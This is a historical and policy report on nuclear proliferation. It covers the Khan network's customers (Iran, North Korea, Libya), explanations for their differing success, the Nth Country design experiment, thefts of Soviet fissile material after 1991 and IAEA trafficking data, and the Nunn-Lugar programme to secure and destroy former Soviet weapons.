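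Iran received used centrifuges in the mid-1990s, but until 1999 it still had difficulty making parts and reliable machines. It tested P-1 centrifuges successfully at the end of the decade and then decided to build a large plant at Natanz. It bought special metals and vacuum equipment abroad and had the components made in domestic workshops, most of them owned by military industries.

In November 2007 inspectors confirmed that Iran had installed 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges at Natanz, 2,952 in all, and had fed uranium into every cascade. Twenty years after the first delivery, the plant was still performing poorly, taking in less uranium than inspectors expected for a plant of that design. Iran said it had reached 4.8% enrichment, but the highest level in the IAEA's samples was 4.0%. A US intelligence estimate from the same year, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, judged with moderate confidence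 that Iran still had significant technical problems running the centrifuges. But by November 2011 Iran had 54 cascades at Natanz and told the IAEA it was feeding 37 of them, or more than 6,000 centrifuges.

The work took Iran nine years, counting from about 1998, when it brought in a university to do further studies. The full twenty years overstates how hard the work was, because Iran hardly tried for the first six and later suspended enrichment under diplomatic pressure until January 2006.

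Iran's experience with the better P-2 design shows more clearly how little a buyer can do with drawings alone. Iran said it did nothing with its 1996 drawings until 2002, because it did not yet have the skills to master centrifuge manufacturing. The private company it then hired could get most materials inside Iran, but not the magnets, bearings or oils. Its owner bought 150 magnets and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled the orders.

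### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Iran went on to enrich uranium far beyond what power reactors need. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, when Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign that the United States later joined. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60% and contained at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities.

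This material needs very little further enrichment to become weapon-grade. Natural uranium contains 993 atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235, and only about 4 of those 993 still have to be removed.

The bombing severely damaged the plants. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, describes satellite images of damage to all three main enrichment plants and to a centrifuge factory. It is much less clear what happened to the uranium. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and in February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. At the end of that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel.

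The 440.9 kilograms is an estimate of Iran's stock on the day the war began, though news reports still give it as the current figure. The IAEA says it does not know how much enriched uranium Iran now has or where it is. It does not know how many centrifuges Iran has either, because since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make them.

Iran may also have an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members on 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnel complex.

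In the same confidential report, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In September the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran replied that it could not discuss new inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, Naharnet (2026) reported. On 19 November, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had demanded that Iran restore access.

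In 1987, a supplier could have delayed Iran considerably by refusing to sell. That is probably no longer true, because Iran has made and run centrifuges for more than twenty-five years. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in the June 2025 war, presumably to deprive Iran of some of that experience, but many more people have worked in the programme.

### North Korea

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took three visitors from Stanford University to a building in the Yongbyon nuclear complex. One of them was Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. On his earlier trips, officials had denied that the country enriched uranium. Hecker had thought North Korea might have a few small cascades, but he saw a clean, modern plant with more than a thousand centrifuges in neat rows (Hecker 2010, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*).

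The chief process engineer said there were 2,000 machines in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. He said they were making low-enriched uranium for a new power reactor. Hecker calculated that the same machines, rearranged, could produce up to 40 kilograms of HEU a year, a little over one significant quantity.

Hecker had no way to check whether the plant was working. His hosts insisted that it was, and he saw nothing that contradicted them. They also said that construction had started only in April 2009 and had finished a few days before his visit. That is at least possible, since the building was a workshop for reactor fuel when Hecker was there in February 2008. But cascades of that size usually take much longer to bring into full operation. He concluded that the North Koreans either had the plant fully running or would soon be able to run it.

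Such speed suggests they had practised somewhere else. Hecker worried most that there was a second plant, of equal or greater size, configured to make HEU. He argued that foreign governments would have trouble finding one, since they had not noticed this plant in the middle of a site they were already watching.

The hosts said they had made every component themselves, but gave no concrete answers when Hecker asked about the rotors and bearings. He judged from what they told him about the rotor metal that the machines were most likely P-2s. He also cited research by David Albright and Paul Brannan showing that North Korea had bought goods through companies in China and had sent specialists to train at Khan's laboratory. He thought North Korea started work on enrichment in the 1970s or 1980s but did not pursue it hard until its dealings with Khan in the 1990s.

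| | Libya | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goods received | 20 P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200; two P-2s; many P-2 parts but no rotors; weapon documents | Parts and drawings in 1987; used P-1s in the mid-1990s; P-2 drawings in 1996 | About two dozen centrifuges, by outside estimates; training in Pakistan |
| Centrifuges in cascades | No complete cascade | 2,952 in 2007; more than 6,000 in use in 2011 | 2,000 in 2010, by its own account |
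| Result | No enriched uranium; programme surrendered in 2003 | 440.9 kg enriched up to 60% by June 2025; present stock unknown | An enrichment plant; HEU stock uncertain |

### Why the results differed

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, such as knowing which small errors in a part will wreck the machine. The best-known case for this is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. The American weapon designers they interviewed described judgement they had acquired over years, from tests and older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if all designing stopped for long enough, this judgement would die with the people who had it, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work even if the documents survived.

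They also pointed to Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Britain still took more than five years from deciding to build a bomb, in January 1947, to testing one, while the original American project had taken about three. Britain had less money and industry to spare, so missing know-how was not the only cause of the slower pace.

MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about people who design bombs, and centrifuge engineering is a different trade. Still, much of the record fits. Pakistan had Khan himself, who had worked on the machines, and Breivik and Toft report that Chinese technicians were at Kahuta in the early 1980s. North Korea sent people to Khan's laboratory. Iran had only paper and parts at first and made little progress, and later, by Albright and Hinderstein's count, it held 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999. (AI developers have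 a similar reason to worry about researchers who leave.)

Libya also had a foreign expert for about a decade, and the network later trained Libyan staff on centrifuges, but the country lacked an organisation that could use the help. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, describes a programme in which scientists often did not come to work, and managers could not simply dismiss them because Libya had so few. Staff left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor. Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, and according to Braut-Hegghammer this left nobody able to plan a complicated project, run it and check the results.

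The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues more broadly in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that nuclear programmes succeed when leaders let scientists and engineers work as professionals, and fail when leaders meddle and promote people for loyalty. By his count, states that started before 1970 took about seven years on average to get a bomb. The few later starters that succeeded took about seventeen, even though much more information was public by then. Tighter export controls and treaties could account for part of the slowdown.

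North Korea is hard to reconcile with any theory that blames dictators for failed nuclear programs. One family has ruled it for its whole existence, and it has both a bomb and an enrichment plant. Braut-Hegghammer's theory fits this case better than Hymans's because it attributes failure to the weakness of the state. North Korea's rulers kept a large bureaucracy and army, and its engineers had been running a reactor and separating plutonium for years before they built the centrifuge hall.

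Iraq, the fourth case, never took up Khan's offer. It bought equipment from Germany and other countries in the late 1980s instead, and Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait. Iraq therefore came much closer to nuclear weapons than Libya did with Khan's help.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, doubts that foreign help was ever essential. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviewed centrifuge development in about twenty countries and concluded that small teams, including ones in developing countries, can build simple machines without outside help. If he is right, governments cannot rely on export controls to stop a determined state. Developing a simple centrifuge from scratch might even be easier than copying a more advanced one, since a team that has made its own mistakes knows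 why each part is the way it is. Iran's long trouble with the P-1 is compatible with this.

Libya's first decade of failure is evidence against reading Kemp too broadly. His argument concerns what a competent team can do, and Libya struggled to assemble one. With so few cases, it is impossible to separate the causes fully, because the countries with better management also had more engineers and better workshops. The table does show, however, that the size of the order did not predict the result.

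### The Nth Country Experiment

The customers' records mostly concern enrichment. The best evidence on weapon design comes from an experiment at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, between 1964 and 1967. Officials there wanted to know how easily one more country, the "Nth", could design a bomb without access to secrets.

The laboratory gave the task to young physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons work. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started it, and Robert Selden joined later, with only two men working on it at a time. They had to design an explosive with a militarily significant yield using only unclassified sources. They did not build anything. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced staff sent back the result it would have produced. After roughly three person-years of work, they had a design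 that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

This is good evidence that secrecy about weapon design was already a weak barrier in the 1960s. The barrier would be even weaker today, because far more physics has been published and computers are much faster. The evidence also suggests that the weapon documents Khan's network sold to Libya were less useful than their secrecy implies, at least to a state with good physicists.

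The experiment is limited evidence about a whole weapons programme. The physicists could assume they had the fissile material, and they never had to cast or machine a part. They also had good American training and the resources of a large laboratory. Because their tests were simulated, they didn't have to build the equipment, run the test or work out whether a strange result came from the design or a faulty instrument, as a real beginner would. The experiment therefore doesn't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since much of the tacit knowledge they describe comes from making and testing real devices.

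### How much time the package saved

Albright and Hinderstein judged that Khan's help let Iran skip many difficult research steps. A buyer did not have to choose a design or find out by trial which approaches fail, and people in the network also knew who sold the parts. The buyer still had to learn to make the centrifuges and keep thousands of them running together.

The states that managed this took about a decade to learn how. Pakistan needed nine years from Khan's return in 1975 to a fully operational plant. Iran needed about nine from the start of its serious effort, and North Korea about ten from the deliveries of around 2000 to the hall that Hecker saw. These intervals are rough, because the starting dates for Iran and North Korea are matters of judgement and North Korea may have had an earlier plant. No one knows how long these states would have taken without Khan's help, but if Kemp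 is right, it may have saved them only a few years.

Libya might have got further if the network had survived. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have been producing significant amounts of HEU by the late 2000s, assuming Khan's partners delivered a complete plant and stayed on to help assemble and operate it. In that case Libya would have depended on the network's engineers for as long as it wanted the plant to run.

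## Soviet nuclear material after 1991 and the thefts that followed

Khan's successful customers spent about a decade learning to enrich uranium. Anyone who stole HEU could skip that work, and in the early 1990s the most likely place to steal it was the former Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left the world's largest stock of fissile material under a security system that had relied on a police state. Over the next few years, employees of several Russian plants and naval bases carried HEU out. Police in at least six other countries have since seized material that probably came from the same stock. The known amounts were small, and the thieves rarely had a buyer.

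### Closed cities and poor records

The Soviet Union made its fissile material in closed cities, which did not appear on maps and which outsiders needed permission to enter. The Frontline documentary *Loose Nukes* (1996) reported that security depended less on gates and guards than on the KGB and generous rewards for nuclear workers. The fences and troops were mainly there to stop an attack from outside. Gennady Pshakin, a safeguards official at a physics institute in Obninsk, near Moscow, said that he and his colleagues had never talked about a threat from inside.

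This made some sense at the time. A Soviet worker who stole uranium could not easily travel abroad, met few foreigners and had nobody to sell it to. But the approach also gave managers little reason to measure their stocks carefully. Under good material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A), staff regularly measure what a plant has and compare it with the plant's records, but Soviet plants did not take full inventories. One reactor building at Obninsk had nearly eight tonnes of weapon-usable material, much of it in tens of thousands of disks small enough to pocket. Staff had mostly checked the material by weight alone, so a thief could in theory have replaced the uranium with something of the same weight.

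Plants also wrote off some material as unavoidable loss, because a little always sticks in pipes and equipment. *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (Mytsykov, 1995) summarised what Russian prosecutors found when they reviewed the industry. At Mayak, a huge plant in the Urals that made plutonium for weapons, the normal loss was between 0.08% and 0.85%, or 0.8 to 8.5 kilograms per tonne of material. The difference is almost one significant quantity of plutonium. A thief could in principle have taken that much from each tonne without the recorded loss looking abnormal.

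### What changed after 1991

Inflation destroyed the value of nuclear workers' salaries, which the government often paid months late. In the autumn of 1996 the head of a weapons laboratory shot himself, apparently in despair that his staff had not been paid for six months. The KGB's successors had less control over people's lives. Borders opened, and traders of every kind moved between Russia, its new neighbours and Europe.

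Employees now had a motive to steal, and the remaining barriers did little to stop them. Mytsykov, an aide to Russia's prosecutor general, found that plant checkpoints had no equipment to detect radioactive material, so guards relied on random searches. In a test at a factory in the closed city of Arzamas-16, sentries failed to stop one in every two or three people carrying material out. A submarine yard kept nuclear material in a building with no alarm, no guard and inadequate locks. Mytsykov still thought Russian plants had fairly good controls overall and rejected press claims that nuclear material was pouring out of them.

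Russia's nuclear regulator, Gosatomnadzor, should have found such faults. A contributor to PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest №1 1996* (1996), a Russian journal on nuclear controls, complained that the Defence Ministry had blocked the regulator's work for years, despite presidential orders in 1992 and 1993. Conditions were still bad in September 1998, when Bunn (1998), in *loose nukes fears*, reported that a sergeant guarding Mayak had shot two of his comrades, wounded another and escaped with an assault rifle. Mayak then held more than 30 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium.

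### Warheads and the suitcase-bomb claims

By Western estimates, the Soviet Union had produced about 1,200 tonnes of HEU and 200 tonnes of plutonium. Some of it was in warheads, and the rest was spread over an estimated 80 to 100 facilities, including fuel plants, research institutes and naval stores. Most of the warheads were in Russia, but Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. Several thousand short-range weapons were also outside Russia, but Russian forces had brought them back by May 1992.

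Warheads were much harder to steal than loose material. A special directorate of the Defence Ministry guarded them, and each was numbered, so a count would show if one was missing. Nobody has confirmed the theft of a warhead. The guarding was not perfect, though. According to Mytsykov, workers at a ship repair yard near Murmansk transferred warheads on a railway ramp that was outside the protected zone and guarded only during transfers.

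In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had been secretary of Russia's Security Council for a few months in 1996, told visiting American congressmen that Russia could not account for 84 suitcase-sized nuclear bombs. A few months later he told CBS television that more than 100 were missing. Russian officials denied it. Alexei Yablokov, a former adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, said that such bombs had existed and had belonged to the KGB, which might explain why they were not in the Defence Ministry's records.

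The United States built nuclear weapons that a soldier could carry, so portable ones are possible. But Lebed never produced any documents, and nobody has found one of the bombs in nearly thirty years. Small weapons also need regular maintenance, partly because many contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every twelve years. A stolen one would probably not work as designed by now. It is more likely that Lebed's staff had incomplete records than that Russia lost dozens of bombs.

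Loose material was the more serious problem, and HEU was the most vulnerable to theft. Bukharin (1997) points out in *Securing Russia's HEU Stocks* that plants and institutes used HEU more widely than plutonium. People can also handle fresh HEU without a sealed enclosure, so many employees had direct access to it for long periods. It is hard to detect because it gives off little radiation.

### Leonid Smirnov at Podolsk

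The first well-documented thief was Leonid Smirnov, an engineer who had worked for about 25 years at Luch, a plant in Podolsk that made reactors for the Soviet space programme. His job was to weigh and record HEU. In 1992 prices were rising far faster than his pay, and he read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium. He later described his theft in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview with the wrong first name in its title.

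Luch wrote off about 3% of its uranium as irretrievable loss. Smirnov worked neatly and lost less, so he could take about 1% a month and the records would still look normal. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a small glass vial with uranium powder, wiped it clean, checked it with a Geiger counter and put it in his pocket. At home he emptied it into a container on his balcony. Camp counts 25 to 30 such removals in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* and argues that a rule against working alone with HEU would probably have prevented or exposed the theft.

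Smirnov stopped when he thought he had matched the 1,200 grams in the article, but he had 1,538. He had no buyer and planned to walk around Moscow dropping hints at company offices. He hoped to make about $500, or two years' salary, to buy a refrigerator and a gas stove. On 9 October 1992 he was waiting for the Moscow train with the uranium in his bag when he met some neighbours, whom the police wanted for stealing batteries. The police arrested all of them, and Smirnov told the officers what he was carrying. A court gave him three years' probation.

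Most accounts of this case, including Smirnov's own, say that the uranium was 90% enriched, but Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, cite an IAEA analyst who put it at 45%.

### Naval fuel near Murmansk

Submarine reactors also run on HEU, and the Northern Fleet stored fresh fuel at several places around Murmansk. On the night of 29 July 1993, thieves at the Andreeva Guba base cut an alarm wire that ran along open ground and forced a padlock with a metal bar. They took two fuel rods, each eight feet long, sawed off the parts containing uranium and hid them in the woods. According to Frontline's *Andreeva Guba*, the guard at the alarm post was one of the thieves. Investigators suspected him at once and soon recovered the 1.8 kilograms of uranium, which was 36% enriched. He and another sailor went to prison. They said two officers had helped them, but a court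 acquitted both for lack of proof.

Four months later a naval officer stole about 4.5 kilograms of HEU from a Murmansk shipyard. His brother worked there and had told him how poor the security was, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'*. They kept the uranium in a garage for about seven months while they looked for a buyer. Then the brother asked a colleague to help find one, and the colleague went to the authorities.

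### Munich and Prague

On 10 August 1994, German police arrested three men who had flown into Munich from Moscow with a suitcase containing 363 grams of plutonium. One of them, Justiniano Torres Benitez, later testified that at the Moscow airport he had kicked the suitcase along the far side of the customs desk. The buyer was an undercover policeman. German agents had offered $260 million for four kilograms, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry says low grade nuclear thefts up*.

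An offer of that size may have prompted the crime. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the magazine Der Spiegel had accused German intelligence of setting up the whole deal. The heads of the service denied it. A parliamentary inquiry heard contradictory evidence. According to the Bundestag's report, a Munich court penalised an informant and an intelligence officer for false testimony connected with the smugglers' trial.

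Russia denied that the plutonium was its own. Laboratories can often identify where nuclear material came from, because each production process leaves characteristic impurities and proportions of isotopes. But they need samples from the plant for comparison, and Frontline's *Munich* notes that neither Russia nor the United States would supply the data for an international collection. Without that data, the German scientists were fairly sure of the origin but could not prove it.

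In the Prague case, Alexander Scherbinin, who was in debt and whose business in Russia had failed, agreed to take uranium abroad for Eduard Baranov, a neighbour in Obninsk. He carried two cylinders of it inside his trousers on trains through Belarus and Poland. He had no buyer when he arrived, and he hid the cylinders in bushes outside Prague for more than a month. His Russian suppliers promised they could deliver five kilograms a month. Middlemen in Prague looked for customers, and one of their samples reached an undercover buyer in the German town of Landshut. In December 1994, after an anonymous tip, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of HEU, enriched to 87.7%, in a parked car.

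Baranov's name also appeared in a letter from Russia's security service asking the Germans to question Torres about his suppliers, so Baranov was probably involved in both cases. In 1996 he confessed to a visiting Czech detective that he had sent Scherbinin, but he would not name his own source, and the Russian officers present did not ask him to. Frontline's reporters found him free, at home in Obninsk. He told them he had signed a promise not to talk.

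### Georgia and Moldova

Later seizures were much smaller. Three times, Georgian police caught sellers with HEU enriched to about 89%, seizing about 170 grams in 2003, 79.5 grams in 2006 and 18 grams in 2010. The 2006 seller, a Russian trader named Oleg Khintsagov, told an undercover agent he could get several kilograms more. In 2010 two Armenians brought the uranium to Tbilisi by train in a lead-lined cigarette box. Police never found a larger stock linked to any of these samples.

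In June 2011, police in Moldova arrested a lawyer, Teodor Chetrus, who had picked up a few grams of HEU and taken them to a man working with the police. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom, reported that the sample matched two others, seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and Paris in 2001. All three came in the same kind of container, and officials traced the uranium to Mayak. Analysts dated the production of the Bulgarian sample to within a month of 30 October 1993. In each case the sellers said they had much more. American officials told the newsroom that their intelligence agencies now believed thieves had enough of this uranium for a bomb, probably outside Russia.

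The matching samples do not show whether the thief ever had a larger stock of uranium. An American forensic scientist who worked on the case noted that the glass ampoule from Bulgaria resembled those in which Russian plants keep a reference sample from each production run. A plant might have dozens on its shelves, and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, said someone could easily sweep a roomful of them into a suitcase. Such a thief could supply authentic samples for years and have nothing else to sell. Only Russia could check its records for a large loss, and it has refused to discuss the matter. It also did not answer Moldova's requests for information about the alleged leader, a former Russian officer who apparently fled to Russia.

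### Insiders, small amounts and missing buyers

The table compares these cases with the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. In the Elektrostal case, an employee of a fuel plant near Moscow took uranium out in a bag of apples.

| Place and year | Material | Share of a significant quantity | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, 1992 | 1.5 kg HEU (90%) | 5.5% | Police wanted his neighbours |
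| Andreeva Guba, 1993 | 1.8 kg HEU (36%) | 2.6% | Security forces found fuel missing |
| Murmansk shipyard, 1993 | 4.5 kg HEU (20%) | 3.6% | A colleague told the authorities |
| Munich, 1994 | 363 g plutonium | 4.5% | Undercover buyer |
| Prague, 1994 | 2.7 kg HEU (87.7%) | 9.6% | Anonymous tip |
| Elektrostal, 1994–95 | 1.7 kg HEU (21%) | 1.4% | Undercover operation |
| Georgia, 2003 | 170 g HEU (89%) | 0.6% | Arrest at the border |
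| Georgia, 2006 | 79.5 g HEU (89%) | 0.3% | Undercover buyer |
| Georgia, 2010 | 18 g HEU (89%) | 0.06% | Undercover buyer |
| Moldova, 2011 | About 4 g HEU (72%) | 0.01% | Undercover buyer |

The hauls fell well short of a significant quantity, even combined. Potter and Sokova list the known cases from 1991 to 2001. Excluding one failed attempt, these cases involved uranium containing a total of about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of one significant quantity.

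Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, found that insiders carried out all but one of the documented thefts, and an insider helped with the other. Most of the thieves in the early 1990s acted alone and stole because they needed money. They looked for buyers only after stealing the uranium, and the buyers they found were usually policemen. Police therefore created most of the demand that appears in these records.

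### Whether only the failures are visible

Police know about these thefts because something went wrong for the thief. A competent group stealing for a buyer it already had would have had no reason to ask colleagues for customers or to hide uranium in bushes. According to Potter and Sokova, analysts in the late 1990s debated whether the amateurs were the whole market or only the part that had been detected.

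The way these cases came to light suggests that there were others. Bunn notes that in virtually all of them, nobody had noticed the material was missing before police seized it, so a plant's clean records are weak evidence that nothing was stolen. Several of the discoveries also happened by chance. Smirnov's arrest was one, and in 1994 German police found six grams of plutonium while searching a man's home in Tengen for an unrelated reason.

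At least one loss remains unexplained. In 1992 an institute at Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, listed about two kilograms of 90% enriched uranium in its inventory. War kept inspectors out until 1997, and when Russian officials returned, the uranium was gone. An institute official later said the amount was 655 grams and had turned up in Poland, then said the institute might have had two kilograms after all. Neither Georgia nor Poland has confirmed a recovery.

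Russian officials have given totals for thefts and attempted thefts of nuclear material that range from zero to 52. Most of the incidents probably involved material unsuitable for weapons. In 2005 the US National Intelligence Council called it "highly unlikely" that Russia had recovered everything stolen, and the CIA repeated that judgement in 2011.

The largest reported case is one of the least certain. In December 1998 the Russian security service in the Chelyabinsk region announced that it had stopped a group of workers from stealing 18.5 kilograms of nuclear material, which an official later identified as HEU. That would have been far more than any other thief took, and it would have shown insiders working as an organised group. But nobody reported a trial, the announcement came two days before the annual holiday for secret-service officers, and some Russian researchers suspected that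 the local security service had invented the plot to impress Moscow.

Some evidence suggests that buyers were scarce. The people behind the Bulgarian, Paris and Moldovan samples, if they were one group, were still looking for a customer after twelve years. In Elektrostal in 2000, another man tried to sell 3.7 kilograms of HEU that an official thought might have been stolen in the mid-1990s. But a seller who found a buyer quickly would not have been on the market long enough for police to notice. So although the record shows that amateurs could steal HEU and usually failed to sell it, we can't tell from it how often professionals succeeded.

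### The IAEA's trafficking database

The IAEA collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control. In March 2026 it counted 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 and judged that 359, nearly 8%, probably involved trafficking or malicious use (Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026)). Another 3,147 probably did not, and there was too little information to judge the rest. Many of the incidents involve things like an industrial radiation source thrown out with scrap metal.

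Few of the 359 incidents involved material usable in a weapon. According to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*, 12 of the 290 trafficking incidents recorded by 2019 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. Bunn's 2009 count was higher, about 18, because he included every theft or loss of HEU or plutonium that a government had confirmed. Most seizures of weapon-usable material have been of gram quantities. The IAEA dates the last seizure of kilograms to 1994, although Russian agents recovered the 1.7 kilograms from Elektrostal in June 1995.

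The trafficking total also includes frauds, in which the material is worthless or not even radioactive. In October 2026, Georgia's security service arrested a man who was allegedly trying to sell uranium-238 to a foreigner for $700,000 (DFWatch, *Man arrested in Georgia accused of trying to sell uranium*, 2026). No one can make a bomb from uranium-238 alone. Newspapers often miss such distinctions. Potter and Sokova found that seizures reported as "weapons-grade" in Georgia and Turkey in 2001 involved low-enriched uranium, and that corrections rarely got much coverage.

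The database also omits a lot, because governments report voluntarily and can choose what to include. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The total rose from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. Outsiders cannot check the entries, since only participating states and some international organisations can see them. The IAEA says it does not know how many sales have succeeded.

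The gaps are largest for the thefts that caused the most concern. When Potter and Sokova compared sources in 2002, the IAEA's confirmed cases since 1993 added up to 8.73 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, while a Stanford University database listed more than 40 kilograms. The IAEA's list omitted Smirnov's theft, both naval fuel thefts near Murmansk, and the uranium missing from Sukhumi.

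## How the Nunn-Lugar programme secured weapons, material and scientists

The thefts of the early 1990s confirmed a fear that American politicians already had. From 1992 the United States paid to move, guard and destroy the nuclear weapons and material that the Soviet Union had left behind, and to give its weapons scientists a reason to stay at home. The effort, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, is better known as the Nunn-Lugar programme, after the senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Some of its results are permanent, but others lasted only if Russia kept up the work after the Americans left, and outsiders have had few ways to check since 2014.

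### A law passed as the Soviet Union fell apart

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried and failed to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup attempt left American politicians unsure who would end up with the Soviet arsenal. Nunn warned that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or the greatest proliferation. According to the National Security Archive, he and Lugar drew on a study funded by the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation.

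Nunn and Lugar attached their proposal to a bill about transferring tanks and artillery to NATO allies, the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. The Senate passed it on 25 November and it became law on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. Its drafters evidently expected the collapse, because they offered help to the Soviet Union, its republics and "any successor entities".

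Congress provided no new money. It let the president move up to $400 million out of the existing defence budget, provided he did not take it from training or major equipment repairs. He first had to certify that a recipient was committed to six things:

- spending substantial sums of its own on destroying weapons
- forgoing excessive military modernisation
- keeping material from destroyed warheads out of new ones
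- letting the United States verify the destruction
- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights

The president could also ask for repayment in oil or minerals. Most of the conditions concerned intentions, which are hard to check, but the United States enforced one in 1997, when it stopped funding Belarus because of its human rights record.

Each government had a reason to accept this arrangement. Russia had promised in arms control treaties to destroy missiles but could not afford to. The United States had spent decades preparing to destroy the same missiles in a war, and William Perry, defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, called the programme "defense by other means". In return for the money, Russia had to let Americans see how it was spent, often at sites that had been secret. In June 1992 the two presidents signed an "umbrella agreement" that gave American staff and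 contractors legal protection while they worked in Russia.

Spending began slowly. In July 1992, *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, an audit by the GAO, which examines federal spending for Congress, found that officials had not yet assigned most of the $400 million to specific projects. Congress nevertheless doubled the limit to $800 million later that year.

### Moving warheads and destroying launchers

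In 1991 the Soviet Union had more than 11,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* says promises of American help contributed to the three smaller states' decision to give up the weapons on their territory. Ukraine also wanted guarantees, and in December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. Russia had collected the last long-range warheads from all three countries by the end of 1996.

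The warheads travelled by rail. The United States paid for containers, safer railway wagons, accident-response vehicles and armoured blankets to protect the warheads from gunfire. By May 2013 it had also paid for 616 train shipments, many of them within Russia, from bases to safer stores or dismantlement plants. According to a budget document, about 48 trainloads carried a total of 1,000 to 1,500 warheads, or 20 to 30 per train. At that rate, the 616 shipments would amount to well over 12,000 warhead deliveries, though some warheads must have travelled more than once.

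Contractors also cut up submarines and bombers, blew up silos and dismantled missiles. Ukraine and the United States argued for years about how to dispose of the solid fuel in 160 SS-24 missile motors, and Ukraine eventually built a plant to wash it out with water.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists the results at the end of May 2013, just before most of this work stopped. The agency calculated its percentages against targets for 2018, which gives 82.2% for warheads. The last column of the table uses the original stock instead, which gives 57%.

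| Item | Stock around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Share of original stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 57% |
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 63% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 | 60% |
| Mobile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 | 45% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 | 67% |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 906 | 100% |
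| Submarine missile launchers | 728 | 492 | 612 | 68% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 | 69% |

A "deactivated" warhead is one that Russia no longer deploys, but it may still be intact. Russia dismantled warheads in its own plants and did not let Americans watch. Most of the deactivations came early in the programme. *Year End Nuclear Progress Report* (Bain, 2005) gives a total of 6,760 for August 2005, so the programme added fewer than 900 in its last eight years.

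### Why a destroyed missile does not prevent a theft

Destroying launchers reduced the number of warheads that Russia could fire at the United States, but it did little to stop leakage, because nobody was going to steal a missile submarine. Removing warheads from missiles can make theft easier for a while, because a warhead on a missile sits in a guarded silo, whereas a dismantled one leaves several kilograms of plutonium or HEU that somebody has to store.

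The programme helped Russia build a fortified store at Mayak, the plutonium plant in the Urals, with room for the material from 25,000 warheads. The US Defense Department also supplied more than 26,000 containers. The store accepted its first material in July 2006, more than fourteen years after the Nunn-Lugar law passed.

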